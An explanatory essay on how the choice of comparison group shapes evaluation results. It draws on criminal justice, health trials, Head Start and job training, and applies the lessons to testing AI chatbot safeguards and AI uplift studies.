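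The weaker studies may have produced much of this gap, because judges tend to imprison people who are more likely to reoffend anyway. Suppose that 60 per cent of high-risk offenders and 30 per cent of low-risk offenders reoffend whatever the sentence. If 70 per cent of people in prison are high-risk, but only 40 per cent of people on probation, then 51 per cent of those imprisoned and 42 per cent of those on probation will reoffend. Prison would appear to raise reoffending by nine percentage points even though it had no effect.

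The results partly fit this reply. Almost half of the 981 estimates were not adjusted for differences between the groups, and their average correlation was 0.098. The adjusted estimates averaged 0.067, about a third less. Fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates came from randomised trials, and 7 per cent came from natural experiments, such as the random assignment of cases to judges.

Petrich and colleagues also describe an earlier review by Villettaz, Gillieron and Killias, which separated results by study design. Across five randomised trials and natural experiments, the odds ratio was 0.95, where 1 means no difference, and chance could explain the difference from 1. Across nine weaker studies, it was 0.68 in favour of the non-custodial sentence. Five studies can easily miss a small effect, but we would expect this contrast if selection were inflating the apparent harm of prison.

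The adjusted estimates in the larger review still showed more reoffending after custody, and Petrich and colleagues found no type of study, sentence or offender for which custody reduced it. They also cite Loeffler and Nagin's 2021 review of 19 natural experiments, which found that, with two exceptions, imprisonment after conviction either had no effect on reoffending or increased it. The evidence that prison does not generally reduce reoffending is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases reoffending by eight points. An evaluator who treated the gap between 54 and 46 as the effect of prison would credit a new alternative with a difference that may be partly due to who is sent to prison.

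Even if the gap in outcomes between prison and probation were measured perfectly, it would not show how much was due to prison and how much to probation, which involves supervision and often conditions. Separating their effects would require a third group of similar offenders who received no sentence, and few courts would allow that for serious crimes.

The review counted offences after the sentence, so it left out any crime that prison prevented by keeping people locked up. A government that wants to know how its sentencing policy will affect total crime has to count those prevented crimes too.

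### Electronic monitoring against two defaults

A court may order electronic monitoring, usually an ankle tag that shows whether someone is at home, for a person it would otherwise have locked up or for one it would otherwise have released or put on probation. Y(D) differs between these two cases, even though the device is the same.

*Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) found that electronic monitoring in Argentina led to far fewer later arrests than prison did. Cases went to judges at random, and some judges used monitoring much more readily than others, which allowed Di Tella and Schargrodsky to compare similar people.

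The Argentine result could mean that tags reduce crime, but it is equally consistent with tags doing nothing and prison making people more likely to reoffend. A government therefore can't conclude from it that tagging people who are now on ordinary probation would reduce crime. *Can Electronic Monitoring Make a Difference?* (Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney, 2000) evaluated programmes in three Canadian provinces and found that monitoring added little to ordinary supervision in the community. Monitored offenders did not reoffend less than others once the researchers allowed for differences in risk.

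The Argentine and Canadian studies also differ in their legal systems, offenders and methods, so the two defaults may not explain the whole contrast. Rivera (2023), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, examined both defaults within one court system, in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Bond court judges there could release people awaiting trial, have them monitored or keep them in jail. Rivera used differences between judges to estimate the effect of monitoring compared with release and with jail.

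Compared with jail, monitoring improved defendants' case outcomes and reduced the cost of later crime. It also increased low-level misconduct before trial, as one would expect, since people in jail have little opportunity for it. Compared with released defendants, monitored defendants missed fewer court dates and faced fewer new cases for minor crimes, but more for breaking the conditions of their bond. Rivera concluded that monitoring was probably an adequate substitute for jail, but it was unclear whether it prevented enough serious crime to justify using it instead of release.

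These findings do not contradict each other. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people reoffend after prison, 42 after monitoring and 42 after release. Monitoring then leads to eight fewer reoffenders per 100 people than prison, but no fewer than release. However good the trial against prison was, a government that monitors people it would otherwise have released spends money without reducing reoffending.

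### Programmes that did worse than nothing

Sometimes the programme causes the harm instead of the default, and the simplest way to find out is to compare its participants with people left alone.

Scared Straight, which prisoners at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey made famous in the 1970s, was meant to frighten teenagers away from crime. Teenagers visited a prison, where inmates serving long sentences told them, often by shouting, what life there was like. A 1978 television documentary publicised the programme, with claims that nearly all participants stayed out of trouble. But many teenagers stop offending without visiting a prison, and the claims were not based on a comparison with similar teenagers who had not taken part.

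Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino, Hollis-Peel and Lavenberg later reviewed nine randomised trials of prison visits for teenagers in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs* (2013). The control groups received no programme. In the trials with usable data, teenagers who visited a prison had about 1.7 times the control group's odds of offending afterwards. If 30 per cent of the control group offended, about 42 per cent of the visitors would.

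With a different comparison, the harm could have gone unnoticed. Suppose that 45 per cent of the same teenagers would have offended again after going to court. A trial comparing prison visits with court would have found that the visits reduced reoffending by three percentage points, and a city might have adopted them as an improvement. The visits would have been better than court, but releasing the teenagers would have prevented far more crime at almost no cost.

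The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, was a much kinder programme. Its organisers matched boys in pairs by age, family, neighbourhood and other characteristics, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would receive help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys and their families for an average of about five years and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The other boys received nothing from the programme.

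In *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects*, McCord (1978) traced the 506 men decades later. About equal numbers in the two groups had committed crimes. But the men who had received help were more likely to have committed a second crime, more often showed signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and tended to die younger. Two-thirds of those who answered her questions about the programme nevertheless said it had helped them.

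The men could not know how they would have turned out without the counsellors, so a satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a success. The matched boys provided an estimate of that counterfactual. McCord tested many outcomes, though, so some of the differences may have arisen by chance. Welsh and colleagues (2019) followed the men's deaths for 72 years after the programme and found no clear difference in mortality. The evidence that the programme helped is very weak, but how much harm it did is less certain.

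One later explanation for the harm is that the boys learned bad behaviour from one another at the summer camps. Petrosino and colleagues list the same process, along with labelling, as a possible reason that court increases offending. If peer influence does contribute, a diversion programme that puts offenders in groups could recreate part of the harm it was meant to avoid. Comparing the programme with court might not reveal this harm, because both would cause it, but comparing it with release could.

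### When court was never the alternative

American juvenile courts handled nearly 1.7 million delinquency cases at intake in 2005, according to figures cited by Petrosino and colleagues. They formally processed almost 60 per cent and diverted or dropped the rest. A study in Bremen, Germany, reported that about 90 per cent of young offenders left the system before a court ruled on their case. Without a new diversion programme, many youths, and in some places most, would still not have gone to court.

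Criminologists call it net-widening when a programme intended as an alternative to prosecution draws in people who would not have been prosecuted. An officer who once would have sent a boy home with a warning now refers him to counselling. Without the programme, the boy would have been released, so the effect of diversion compared with court does not apply to him. In their 2013 summary, Petrosino and colleagues say that their evidence does not support extending diversion programmes to juveniles like him.

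A diversion programme may even harm a youth whom the police would otherwise have released. Wilson and colleagues cite the concern that a youth who misses a counselling appointment may enter the justice system for breaking the terms of his diversion, when a warning would have ended the matter. In a hypothetical town, a new programme takes 200 youths, 50 of whom would otherwise have gone to court and 150 of whom the police would have released. A few of those 150 enter the justice system because they break the programme's terms.

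| What would have happened without the programme | Youths | Reoffending without the programme | Reoffending with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 50 | 50% (25 youths) | 44% (22 youths) |
| Release | 150 | 20% (30 youths) | 22% (33 youths) |
| All | 200 | 27.5% (55 youths) | 27.5% (55 youths) |

The programme prevents three of the youths who would have gone to court from reoffending, but it leads three others, whom the police would have released, to reoffend, so its total effect is zero. The town could still report that only 27.5 per cent of its participants reoffended, compared with 50 per cent of youths who went to court before the programme began. It could also cite a sound randomised trial in which diversion reduced reoffending from 50 to 44 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but they compare diversion with court, whereas the police would have released three-quarters of the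 participants.

If p is the share of participants who would otherwise have gone to court, the average effect in percentage points is −6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 8p. The programme reduces reoffending only if p is above one quarter. Counselling 200 people also costs more than counselling 50, so the town would want p to be well above one quarter.

A chatbot safeguard can widen the net too. Suppose a developer tests a scripted referral to a crisis line on conversations in which the released chatbot gives dangerous answers, and the script does better. The developer then switches it on for everyone who mentions feeling low. For most of those users, the script replaces a sensible reply rather than a dangerous one, and some may find it so unhelpful that they stop talking about the problem.

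Randomisation does not remove the difficulty if it happens at the wrong point. In 8 of the 24 experiments whose timing Petrosino and colleagues could establish, researchers randomised juveniles already referred to a diversion programme and sent some of them to court. This gives a fair comparison between diversion and court. But if some of the referred juveniles would ordinarily have gone home instead of to court, the result overstates what the programme achieves in normal use.

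To estimate the effect of adopting the programme, researchers could ask officers, before random assignment, to write down what they would do with each youth if the programme did not exist. Youths in the comparison group would then be sent to court or released, as the officer had written. The records would also give an estimate of p, although officers who knew that the programme's funding depended on their answers might write "court" more often than they would choose it.

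## Choosing what the comparison group receives: practice in health trials

Psychologists who test a therapy for depression have to decide what the comparison group will get, and their decision can change the result. People outside the trial might do nothing, take tablets, wait months for an appointment or talk to a chatbot, so the default is harder to identify than in policing, where an officer can often say whether a particular boy would have gone to court.

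In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel of experts to resolve the frequent arguments about what the comparison group should receive. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) sets out the panel's procedure. Researchers start with the trial's main question and pick the comparison that answers it best. They then look for barriers to using that comparison, such as ethics or cost. If a small change to the comparison would remove a barrier, they make it. Otherwise they look for another comparison that answers the same question, and if there is none, they reconsider the question. They deal with the comparison's lesser weaknesses last, and may have to accept and report some of them.

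The order matters because researchers can easily change the question by accident. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether to buy a counselling app, and researchers plan to compare the app with the clinic's ordinary service. A reviewer objects that the app's users will get more attention, so the researchers give the comparison group a dummy app that takes equally long to use. The trial can now show whether the app's content matters, but the clinic would never offer patients a dummy app, and it still doesn't know whether the real one would improve on its present service.

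### No treatment and waiting lists

If the question is whether a treatment works at all, the natural comparison is a group that receives nothing. This is the closest a health trial comes to Y(0), and it allows for people who would have recovered anyway. According to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, trials with treated, placebo and untreated groups suggest that spontaneous change accounts for about 35 per cent of the improvement in depression and 45 per cent of the improvement in nausea.

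However, untreated participants know they are getting nothing. They may feel let down and rate their mood lower as a result, or they may look for help elsewhere. Leaving a group untreated may also be unethical. On the strictest reading of the Declaration of Helsinki, a code of ethics for medical research, it is acceptable only if the illness is minor and no effective therapy exists.

Researchers often try to meet that objection with a waiting list, so that the comparison group gets the same treatment after the trial. Freedland and colleagues cite evidence against the common assumption that a waiting list is equivalent to no treatment. The evidence comes from a network meta-analysis of psychotherapy for depression by Furukawa and colleagues (2014). A network meta-analysis can compare two conditions that few trials have compared directly. If therapy beats waiting lists by more than it beats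 no treatment, we can infer that people do worse on a waiting list than with no treatment. Furukawa and colleagues found that pattern, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2014) found it for social anxiety.

This kind of inference has the same weakness as subtracting one set of diversion experiments from another, because the trials with waiting lists may differ from the others in their patients or methods. But *The Other Side of the Coin* describes two plausible reasons for a real effect. People on a waiting list may expect not to improve, and they may give up their own ways of coping because effective help is on its way. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* describes a smoking trial in which some participants who had to wait decided to put off quitting.

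Suppose 45 of 100 patients recover with therapy, 30 with no treatment and 20 on a waiting list. The therapy would appear to produce 15 extra recoveries in a trial against no treatment, and 25 in a trial against a waiting list. The difference of ten comes from the harm done by waiting. A trial could also understate a treatment's benefit. For example, filling in questionnaires about drinking may prompt people in the comparison group to drink less.

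A waiting-list comparison is easiest to defend where patients already wait for treatment. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, where long waits for non-urgent treatment are normal, so a waiting list is close to usual care. Most chatbot users are not waiting for anything, so a developer that told half of them a safer version would arrive next month would be creating a waiting list, and some might postpone seeing a doctor until then.

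### Sham conditions

A sham condition helps to show how or why an intervention works. It matches the intervention in time, attention and appearance but leaves out the part thought to make it work. In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a therapy for trauma, patients move their eyes from side to side while they recall what happened. At least 15 trials have compared the therapy with and without the eye movements, and Freedland and colleagues point out that no other comparison would have suited the question of whether the eye movements contribute to the effect.

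Few therapies have a part that is so easy to remove. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial that tested whether cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) does more than general support and attention to prevent depression from returning. The comparison group had lessons about depression. Both groups were offered 16 sessions, but each lesson was half an hour shorter than a CBT session, and 73 per cent of the comparison group attended at least 12 sessions, compared with 87 per cent of the CBT group. The lessons were a different and less engaging treatment, so a difference in outcomes could reflect attendance as much as content.

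A sham can also be more active than its designers intended. An e-cigarette without nicotine, used as a placebo, still gives a smoker something to hold and inhale. *E-cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, a commentary on a trial called E3, reports that nicotine e-cigarettes helped more people quit than usual care did, while quit rates with and without nicotine were similar. The habit of vaping may therefore explain much of the benefit, although people in all the groups also got nicotine from other products.

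For the dieting chatbot's warning, a sham might be a message of the same length about privacy. If both messages reduced crash diets equally, the benefit would come from the interruption, and the developer could drop the wording about diets. Dropping it would be useful if it annoys users or suggests crash diets to them.

### Usual care and the best available treatment

A trial meant to decide whether to adopt an intervention has to compare it with a real alternative. In health trials this is usually the care patients would get anyway, and the closest equivalent for an AI product is default deployment. Usual care varies, however. Freedland and colleagues note that American family doctors have a guideline on helping patients stop smoking but follow it inconsistently. If a trial adds a counselling programme to ordinary practice, the result therefore depends partly on how consistently the participating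 doctors follow the guideline.

The researchers could instead make every doctor in the trial follow the guideline. The programme is then compared with good care, which is a harder and more uniform test. This is the right comparison if clinics could realistically reach that standard without the programme. Otherwise, a programme that would help their patients may look worthless.

Strong comparisons also need large trials, as with the medicines chatbot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised difference of d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. A therapy that beats no treatment by 0.8 needs 25 people per group. If it beats the best existing therapy by only 0.2, it needs 400. (A non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is not much worse than another, is a different design.)

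Freedland and colleagues describe an argument for changing the comparison as research proceeds. In early research, the greater danger is abandoning a promising treatment because a small trial tested it against a strong rival. Once clinics are about to adopt the treatment, it is more dangerous to approve something useless because it beat a weak comparison. By this reasoning, a safeguard that has beaten an unprotected model in the laboratory still needs to be tested against the product's existing safeguards before release.

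Freedland and colleagues advise caution about including two comparison groups as a compromise, because a third group costs money, exposes more people to the experiment and can produce results that are hard to interpret. In a trial meant to choose between two treatments, they would regard an untreated group as unnecessary. That seems right when both treatments are known to be better than nothing. It is less convincing when the default may be harmful, as in the Turkish schools, because somebody has to decide whether to keep offering it.

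### Was the high-volume group getting ordinary care?

Patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe failure of the lungs, usually need a ventilator. Doctors have to set the tidal volume, the amount of air the machine pushes in with each breath, and too much can injure the lungs further. In 2000 the ARDS Network, a group of NIH-funded researchers, reported a trial of 861 patients that compared tidal volumes of 6 and 12 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* recounts that the trial stopped early because fewer people were dying in the low-volume group. About 31 per cent of that group died, against close to 40 per cent of the high-volume group.

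The trial plainly supports 6 over 12. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* objects that 12 was somewhat higher than doctors usually chose, so the trial may have shown that 12 is dangerous rather than that 6 is superior. *Physiology versus evidence-based guidance for critical care practice* adds that earlier trials comparing volumes of about 7 and 10 found no difference. Tobin (2022), a critic of current guidelines, goes further in *ARDS* and says that nobody has proved 6 better than 11 or any volume in between.

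Suppose most doctors were using a volume of 10, and 33 per cent of patients would have died at that volume. Reducing it to 6 would then save two lives per 100, although the trial's comparison shows a gain of nine. The difference of seven would arise because the comparison group was treated worse than patients elsewhere.

The trialists called the higher volumes "traditional" in the title of their report. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* supports this description, saying that doctors commonly used 12 to 15 millilitres per kilogram in the early decades of treating the syndrome. The units may also explain part of the disagreement. The ARDS Network calculated volumes from a patient's ideal weight. If a patient weighed a fifth more than that, a doctor who gave 10 millilitres per kilogram of actual weight was giving the same volume as the trial's 12 per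 kilogram of ideal weight.

The earlier trials don't settle the matter either, since a trial can miss a real difference, especially if it is small. Knowing the average volume in 2000 wouldn't be enough, because doctors may have used less air for patients with stiffer lungs. If so, a fixed volume of 12 was harsher on those patients than ordinary care would have been, even if 12 was the average.

A third group, treated as each doctor saw fit, would have let researchers measure the effect directly against ordinary practice. The problem was important enough for the NIH and other federal agencies to hold a meeting on usual-care groups in November 2005. *Considering Usual Medical Care in Clinical Trial Design* reports that Taylor Thompson presented the ARDS Network's case there.

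### E-cigarettes and a harmful default

The ordinary alternative to e-cigarettes is harmful, since most people who use them to quit smoking would otherwise go on smoking. The latest Cochrane review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), covers 104 studies with 30,366 participants. Its main outcome is whether smokers had stopped for at least six months.

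| Comparison group | Quitters per 100 in that group | Quitters per 100 with nicotine e-cigarettes | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 6 | 9 | 1.55 (1.28 to 1.88) | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | 8 | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.70) | Moderate |
| Behavioural support or no support | 4 | 7 | 1.78 (1.42 to 2.25) | Low |

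Lindson and colleagues assume the figures for the comparison groups to turn the ratios into numbers of people. The largest ratio comes from the weakest comparison, as expected. The evidence for that comparison is also the least certain, because participants knew which group they were in and the groups received different amounts of support.

Reported side effects also change with the comparison. When e-cigarettes were compared with nicotine replacement, 31 people in 100 in each group reported an unwanted effect. When they were compared with behavioural support or nothing, 61 in 100 reported one with e-cigarettes and 50 in 100 without, though the interval included no difference and Lindson and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain. If the difference is real, one explanation is that patches and gum irritate people about as often as e-cigarettes do, in which case a trial against patches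 would not reveal the side effects that both products share.

No row of the table compares vaping with using no nicotine. All the participants smoked at the start, and it would be hard to justify asking non-smokers to take up vaping for a trial. The last row is close to a comparison with continued smoking, since about 96 of every 100 people in the comparison group were still smoking, but its outcome is how many people quit, not disease.

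Whether vaping reduces harm therefore depends on what each person would otherwise have done. Suppose, for illustration, that a lifetime of smoking does 100 units of harm, a lifetime of vaping does 20, and using neither does none. A person who vapes instead of smoking avoids 80 units. A smoker who would have quit with patches but vapes for life instead suffers an extra 20, as does a teenager who vapes for life but would never have smoked. On these figures, vaping reduces total harm only if more than one vaper in five would otherwise have gone on smoking.

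Trials in smokers can support offering e-cigarettes to smokers, but they provide little evidence about selling them to teenagers. Likewise, a safer version of a companion chatbot may help its existing users without being good for a lonely teenager who has never used one.

### Therapy chatbots

Studies of therapy chatbots have used several of these comparisons, and some have used none. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had no comparison group when they followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. The NIH panel accepts such studies while developers are still working out whether people will use a treatment, but regards them as uninformative about whether a mature treatment works.

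The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the main result as an average 51 per cent reduction in depressive symptoms among users. That figure measures users' change over time, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

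The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports results for Therabot users and a waiting-list group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22, a difference of 3.7. People still waiting for Therabot therefore improved more than half as much over eight weeks as people using it.

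A difference of 3.5 points is still substantial, but the effect compared with no treatment would be smaller if being on a waiting list makes people improve less than they otherwise would. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The treatment included staff as well as a chatbot. They checked its messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. A version released without those staff would be a different intervention.

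The trial also does not show whether Therabot's training in therapy makes it better than an ordinary chatbot, which many people already have on their phones. Heinz and colleagues say future research should include an active comparison.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made such a comparison with a different product, ChatMind. They assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to nine sessions with ChatMind, nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The third group, which the paper calls assessment-only, just filled in questionnaires. But everyone had been promised ChatMind afterwards, so by the NIH panel's definition this group was a waiting list.

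PHQ-9 scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the waiting-list group, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. In the notation of the earlier sections, Y(I) − Y(0) is −2.67 and Y(D) − Y(0) is −2.47, where Y(0) is the outcome for people who waited. Y(I) − Y(D), the benefit of ChatMind over the chatbot people would probably have used instead, is therefore about −0.2. A trial that compared ChatMind only with a waiting list would have put its benefit at the full 2.67 points.

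This was a pilot with 147 participants, at least a third of whom dropped out. The interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so either could be usefully better. The participants were also less ill than Therabot's participants. The trial gives a developer good reason to test the next specialised chatbot against a general one, though it doesn't show that specialised chatbots are pointless.

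### Withholding a safeguard that people believe in

The usual justification for withholding an intervention from a trial's comparison group is equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which group will do better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that it is enough for experts as a community to disagree, or for them to be likely to disagree if they looked at the evidence, even if an individual doctor is not uncertain. A doctor who favours one treatment can then enrol patients honestly, knowing that informed colleagues favour the other.

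By this standard, an engineer's confidence in her own safeguard does not rule out a trial. The people who ran Scared Straight were confident too. But if good trials have already shown that a safeguard prevents serious harm in similar products and users, equipoise is absent, and withholding the safeguard just to get a cleaner estimate would be wrong.

A developer can weigh the harm of withholding a safeguard during a trial against the harm of adopting one that backfires. Suppose the developer of the dieting chatbot is 80 per cent sure that its warning prevents 10 crash diets per 1,000 users, and thinks that otherwise it causes 10 more. It has 20,000 users now and expects another 100,000 later. If it randomises the present users, 10,000 of them go without the warning, which causes an expected 60 extra crash diets (80 per cent of 100, minus 20 per cent of 100). But the trial also removes a 20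 per cent chance of 1,000 extra crash diets among later users, which prevents an expected 200, so it is worth running. If the developer were 95 per cent sure, the trial would cause an expected 90 crash diets and prevent 50, and the developer should simply add the warning. The two figures are equal when the developer is about 92 per cent sure.

Totals are not the only consideration, since the people who bear the burdens of the trial are not the ones who gain from it. One reply is that the comparison group is no worse off than it would have been without the trial. Critics of the ARDS Network's trial could say that this was untrue of its high-volume group. The reply is also weaker for a technology company than for a doctor, because the doctor did not cause the patient's illness, while the company built the chatbot and could change it at any time. If the company already has strong evidence that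 the default chatbot is hurting people, continuing to offer it to half of them as a comparison is hard to excuse.

How much participants have to give up matters too. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* notes that ethics boards often allow researchers to ask a comparison group not to exercise, but that this may be unethical over a long period or with people at risk. Similarly, asking students to manage without a chatbot for an afternoon is easy to defend, but telling people with depression to avoid every source of support for three months would not be.

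Researchers can often reduce the ethical problem without changing the research question. Both groups can keep all existing safeguards, including referral to a crisis line, so that the trial withholds only the new one. If the developer has to introduce the safeguard gradually anyway, it can draw lots to decide which users get it first, without promising the others a date. It can also decide in advance what result would end the trial early, as one did in the ARDS Network's trial, and have people outside the company check for it.

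## Checking what the comparison group actually received

A person on the waiting list for a therapy chatbot can open ChatGPT the same evening. If many people do, the trial compares one chatbot with another, even though the researchers planned to compare a chatbot with waiting. Economists call this substitution, which means that members of the comparison group get the intervention, or something like it, from another source. Some people who are offered the intervention also never use it. Both problems make the two groups' experiences more alike, and usually their outcomes too.

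Suppose a school district gives half of its students accounts for a tutoring chatbot, and 90 per cent of that half use it. Another 30 per cent of the other half use it too. The half given accounts scores 6 points higher on average in the end-of-year exam.

Whether the 6 points need correcting depends partly on how students in the comparison group got the tutor. If they bought subscriptions, as they would have without the trial, their use is part of the default, and 6 points is the right estimate of the effect of the district's offer. If they borrowed accounts from classmates, they had the tutor only because of the trial, and 6 points is too low. In both cases, 6 points underestimates how much the tutor helps a student who would otherwise have gone without it.

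### Dividing by the difference in exposure

Because the district assigned students randomly, both halves contain the same mix of people. If nobody avoids the tutor because of the offer, 30 per cent of students would use it with or without an account from the district, and 10 per cent would not use it in either case. The other 60 per cent use it only if the district offers it. The offer makes no difference to the first two kinds of student, so the whole gap between the averages has to come from the 60 per cent. If the tutor raises their marks by x, then 0.6x = 6, and x is 10. In general:

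effect on those whose exposure the offer changed = difference in average outcomes ÷ difference in the share exposed

Here that is 6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 10. This result applies only to the 60 per cent. The students who found the tutor for themselves may gain more or less from it, and the trial can't show which, because none of them went without it.

The correction also scales up the uncertainty along with the estimate, so it doesn't restore the lost precision. If the interval around the 6 points ran from 1 to 11, the interval around the 10 would run from about 1.7 to 18.3. To be as precise as a trial in which everyone did as the district intended, this one would need about 2.8 times as many students (1 ÷ 0.6²).

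Dropping the comparison students who used the tutor can make the tutor look better than it is. Those students sought it out, so they may be the keenest in their year, and removing them would leave a weaker group to compare with the students who had accounts.

### How the correction can fail

The calculation assumes that an offer affects marks only by getting students to use the tutor, that one student's use does not affect another's marks, that both groups use the same tutor, and that the district knows how many students used it. The table gives the true effect that would produce the same 6-point gap if one of these assumptions were false. The rows about other tutors also assume that everyone gains equally from a given tutor.

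| What really happened (invented) | Calculation | True effect of the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 6 ÷ 0.6 | 10 |
| Students without an offer lost heart, and their marks fell by 1.5 points | (6 − 1.5) ÷ 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Students with accounts passed on tips that raised everyone else's marks by 1.2 points | (6 + 1.2) ÷ 0.6 | 12 |
| The 30 per cent used a different tutor, half as effective | 6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.15) | 8 |
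| The 30 per cent used a different tutor, twice as effective | 6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) | 20 |
| Half of the comparison group used the tutor, but many of them hid it | 6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) | 15 |

The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages. Suppose 10 per cent of students use the tutor only if the school refuses it to them, and 70 per cent use it only if the school offers it. If everyone who uses it gains 10 points, the correction gives 10. But if the contrary students gain 20 points and the others 10, the gap in average scores between the groups falls from 6 points to 5, and the correction gives 8.3, which is less than either kind of student gained.

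Randomly assigned groups can also become less comparable later. If struggling students in the comparison group leave the school before the exam, the group's average will rise and the tutor will look less useful.

Researchers can guard against some of these failures by randomising at the level at which people influence each other, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. The district could give accounts to whole schools instead of individual students, which would make it harder for students with accounts to share tips and passwords with the comparison group. It would then need more students, because students at the same school tend to have similar results.

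### Job training and Head Start

*Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (James Heckman and colleagues, 2000) examines an experiment in which both problems were severe. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly accepted or turned away about 20,000 applicants to the main American training programme for poor and unemployed people, set up under the Job Training Partnership Act. Among applicants whom staff had recommended for classroom training, just over half of those accepted took any, and roughly a third of those turned away found a course elsewhere.

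Only about one person in five therefore trained because of the offer. With the training rates rounded to 55 and 33 per cent, a $220 rise in earnings per accepted applicant would mean a $1,000 rise for each person who trained because of the offer.

Heckman and colleagues argue that when a programme does little better than its close substitutes, people often wrongly take this as evidence that training is useless. If a government looking for savings closes only this programme, many applicants will train elsewhere, so the $220 is a fair guide to what they will lose. If it stops paying for training altogether, those other courses may disappear too, and the $1,000 is the better guide.

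The larger figure requires stronger assumptions. The outside courses must have been as good as the programme's own, and the programme must have done nothing for people who never took a class. Someone who dropped out but got the programme's help looking for a job may well have earned more because of that help.

Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for children from poor families, raises a further difficulty, because a child without a place could be at another preschool or at home. From 2002, a national experiment drew lots for places among families who had applied. Kline and Walters (2016) reanalysed it in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*. In the first year, the children were divided roughly like this:

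| Where the children went | Offered a Head Start place | Not offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82% | 14% |
| Another preschool | 8% | 31% |
| No preschool | 10% | 55% |

The offer of a Head Start place raised first-year test scores by about 0.17 standard deviations. It raised Head Start attendance by 68 percentage points, so the effect on children who attended because of the offer was about 0.25 standard deviations. But that figure mixes two comparisons. The share of children at other preschools fell by 23 points, so about a third of those who attended because of the offer would otherwise have been at another preschool, and the rest would have stayed at home.

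If c is the effect of moving from another preschool and h is the effect of moving from home care, then 0.25 is roughly 0.34c + 0.66h. One lottery gives one equation, which can't be solved for two unknowns. Kline and Walters estimated both effects by modelling how families choose between preschools, using the fact that the alternatives differed across places and families. They estimated that h was about 0.37 and that c was close to zero, though the true value of c could be zero.

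As a rough check on the arithmetic, if other preschools were as good as Head Start, c would be zero and h would be 0.25 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.38. However, the separate estimates depend on the model of family choice, while the 0.25 depends only on the assumptions behind the simple correction.

Head Start looks about 50% more effective than the experiment's average suggests when compared with home care, but it seems to add nothing to test scores when compared with other preschools. However, governments were already paying for many of those preschools, so they saved money when a child moved to Head Start. Kline and Walters show that counting these savings can turn an unfavourable cost-benefit assessment of the programme into a favourable one.

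A developer that launches a safer companion chatbot will have the same mixture, with some users coming from a more harmful chatbot and others from none. The developer can't learn from one average effect what happened to either group. If it asks people before random assignment which chatbots they already use, it can at least report results for the two groups separately.

### Uplift studies and the "internet-only" group

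Uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do, often compare AI users with people who have only the internet. If some of the internet group use AI anyway, which is called substitution, a study of dangerous skills will make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate at a task from 10 to 30 per cent. If 70 per cent of the AI group use it, and 20 per cent of the internet group secretly use it, the success rates will be 24 and 14 per cent. The measured uplift will be 10 points, half of the real effect of using AI.

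Limiting a comparison group to the internet no longer guarantees that its members work without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. The standard covers question-and-answer tests, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. The appendix notes that search engines increasingly build in AI and that AI writes a growing share of the content they find, so members of the comparison group may use AI without looking for it. Anthropic has described its comparison group as having "2023 level online resources", but some parts of the internet were already quite different by 2025.

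Participants may also break the rules. McCaslin and colleagues note that members of the comparison group can use commercial chatbots after hours, unlike patients in most drug trials, who can't buy the experimental drug. If participants know each other, the comparison group can also get the AI's advice second-hand.

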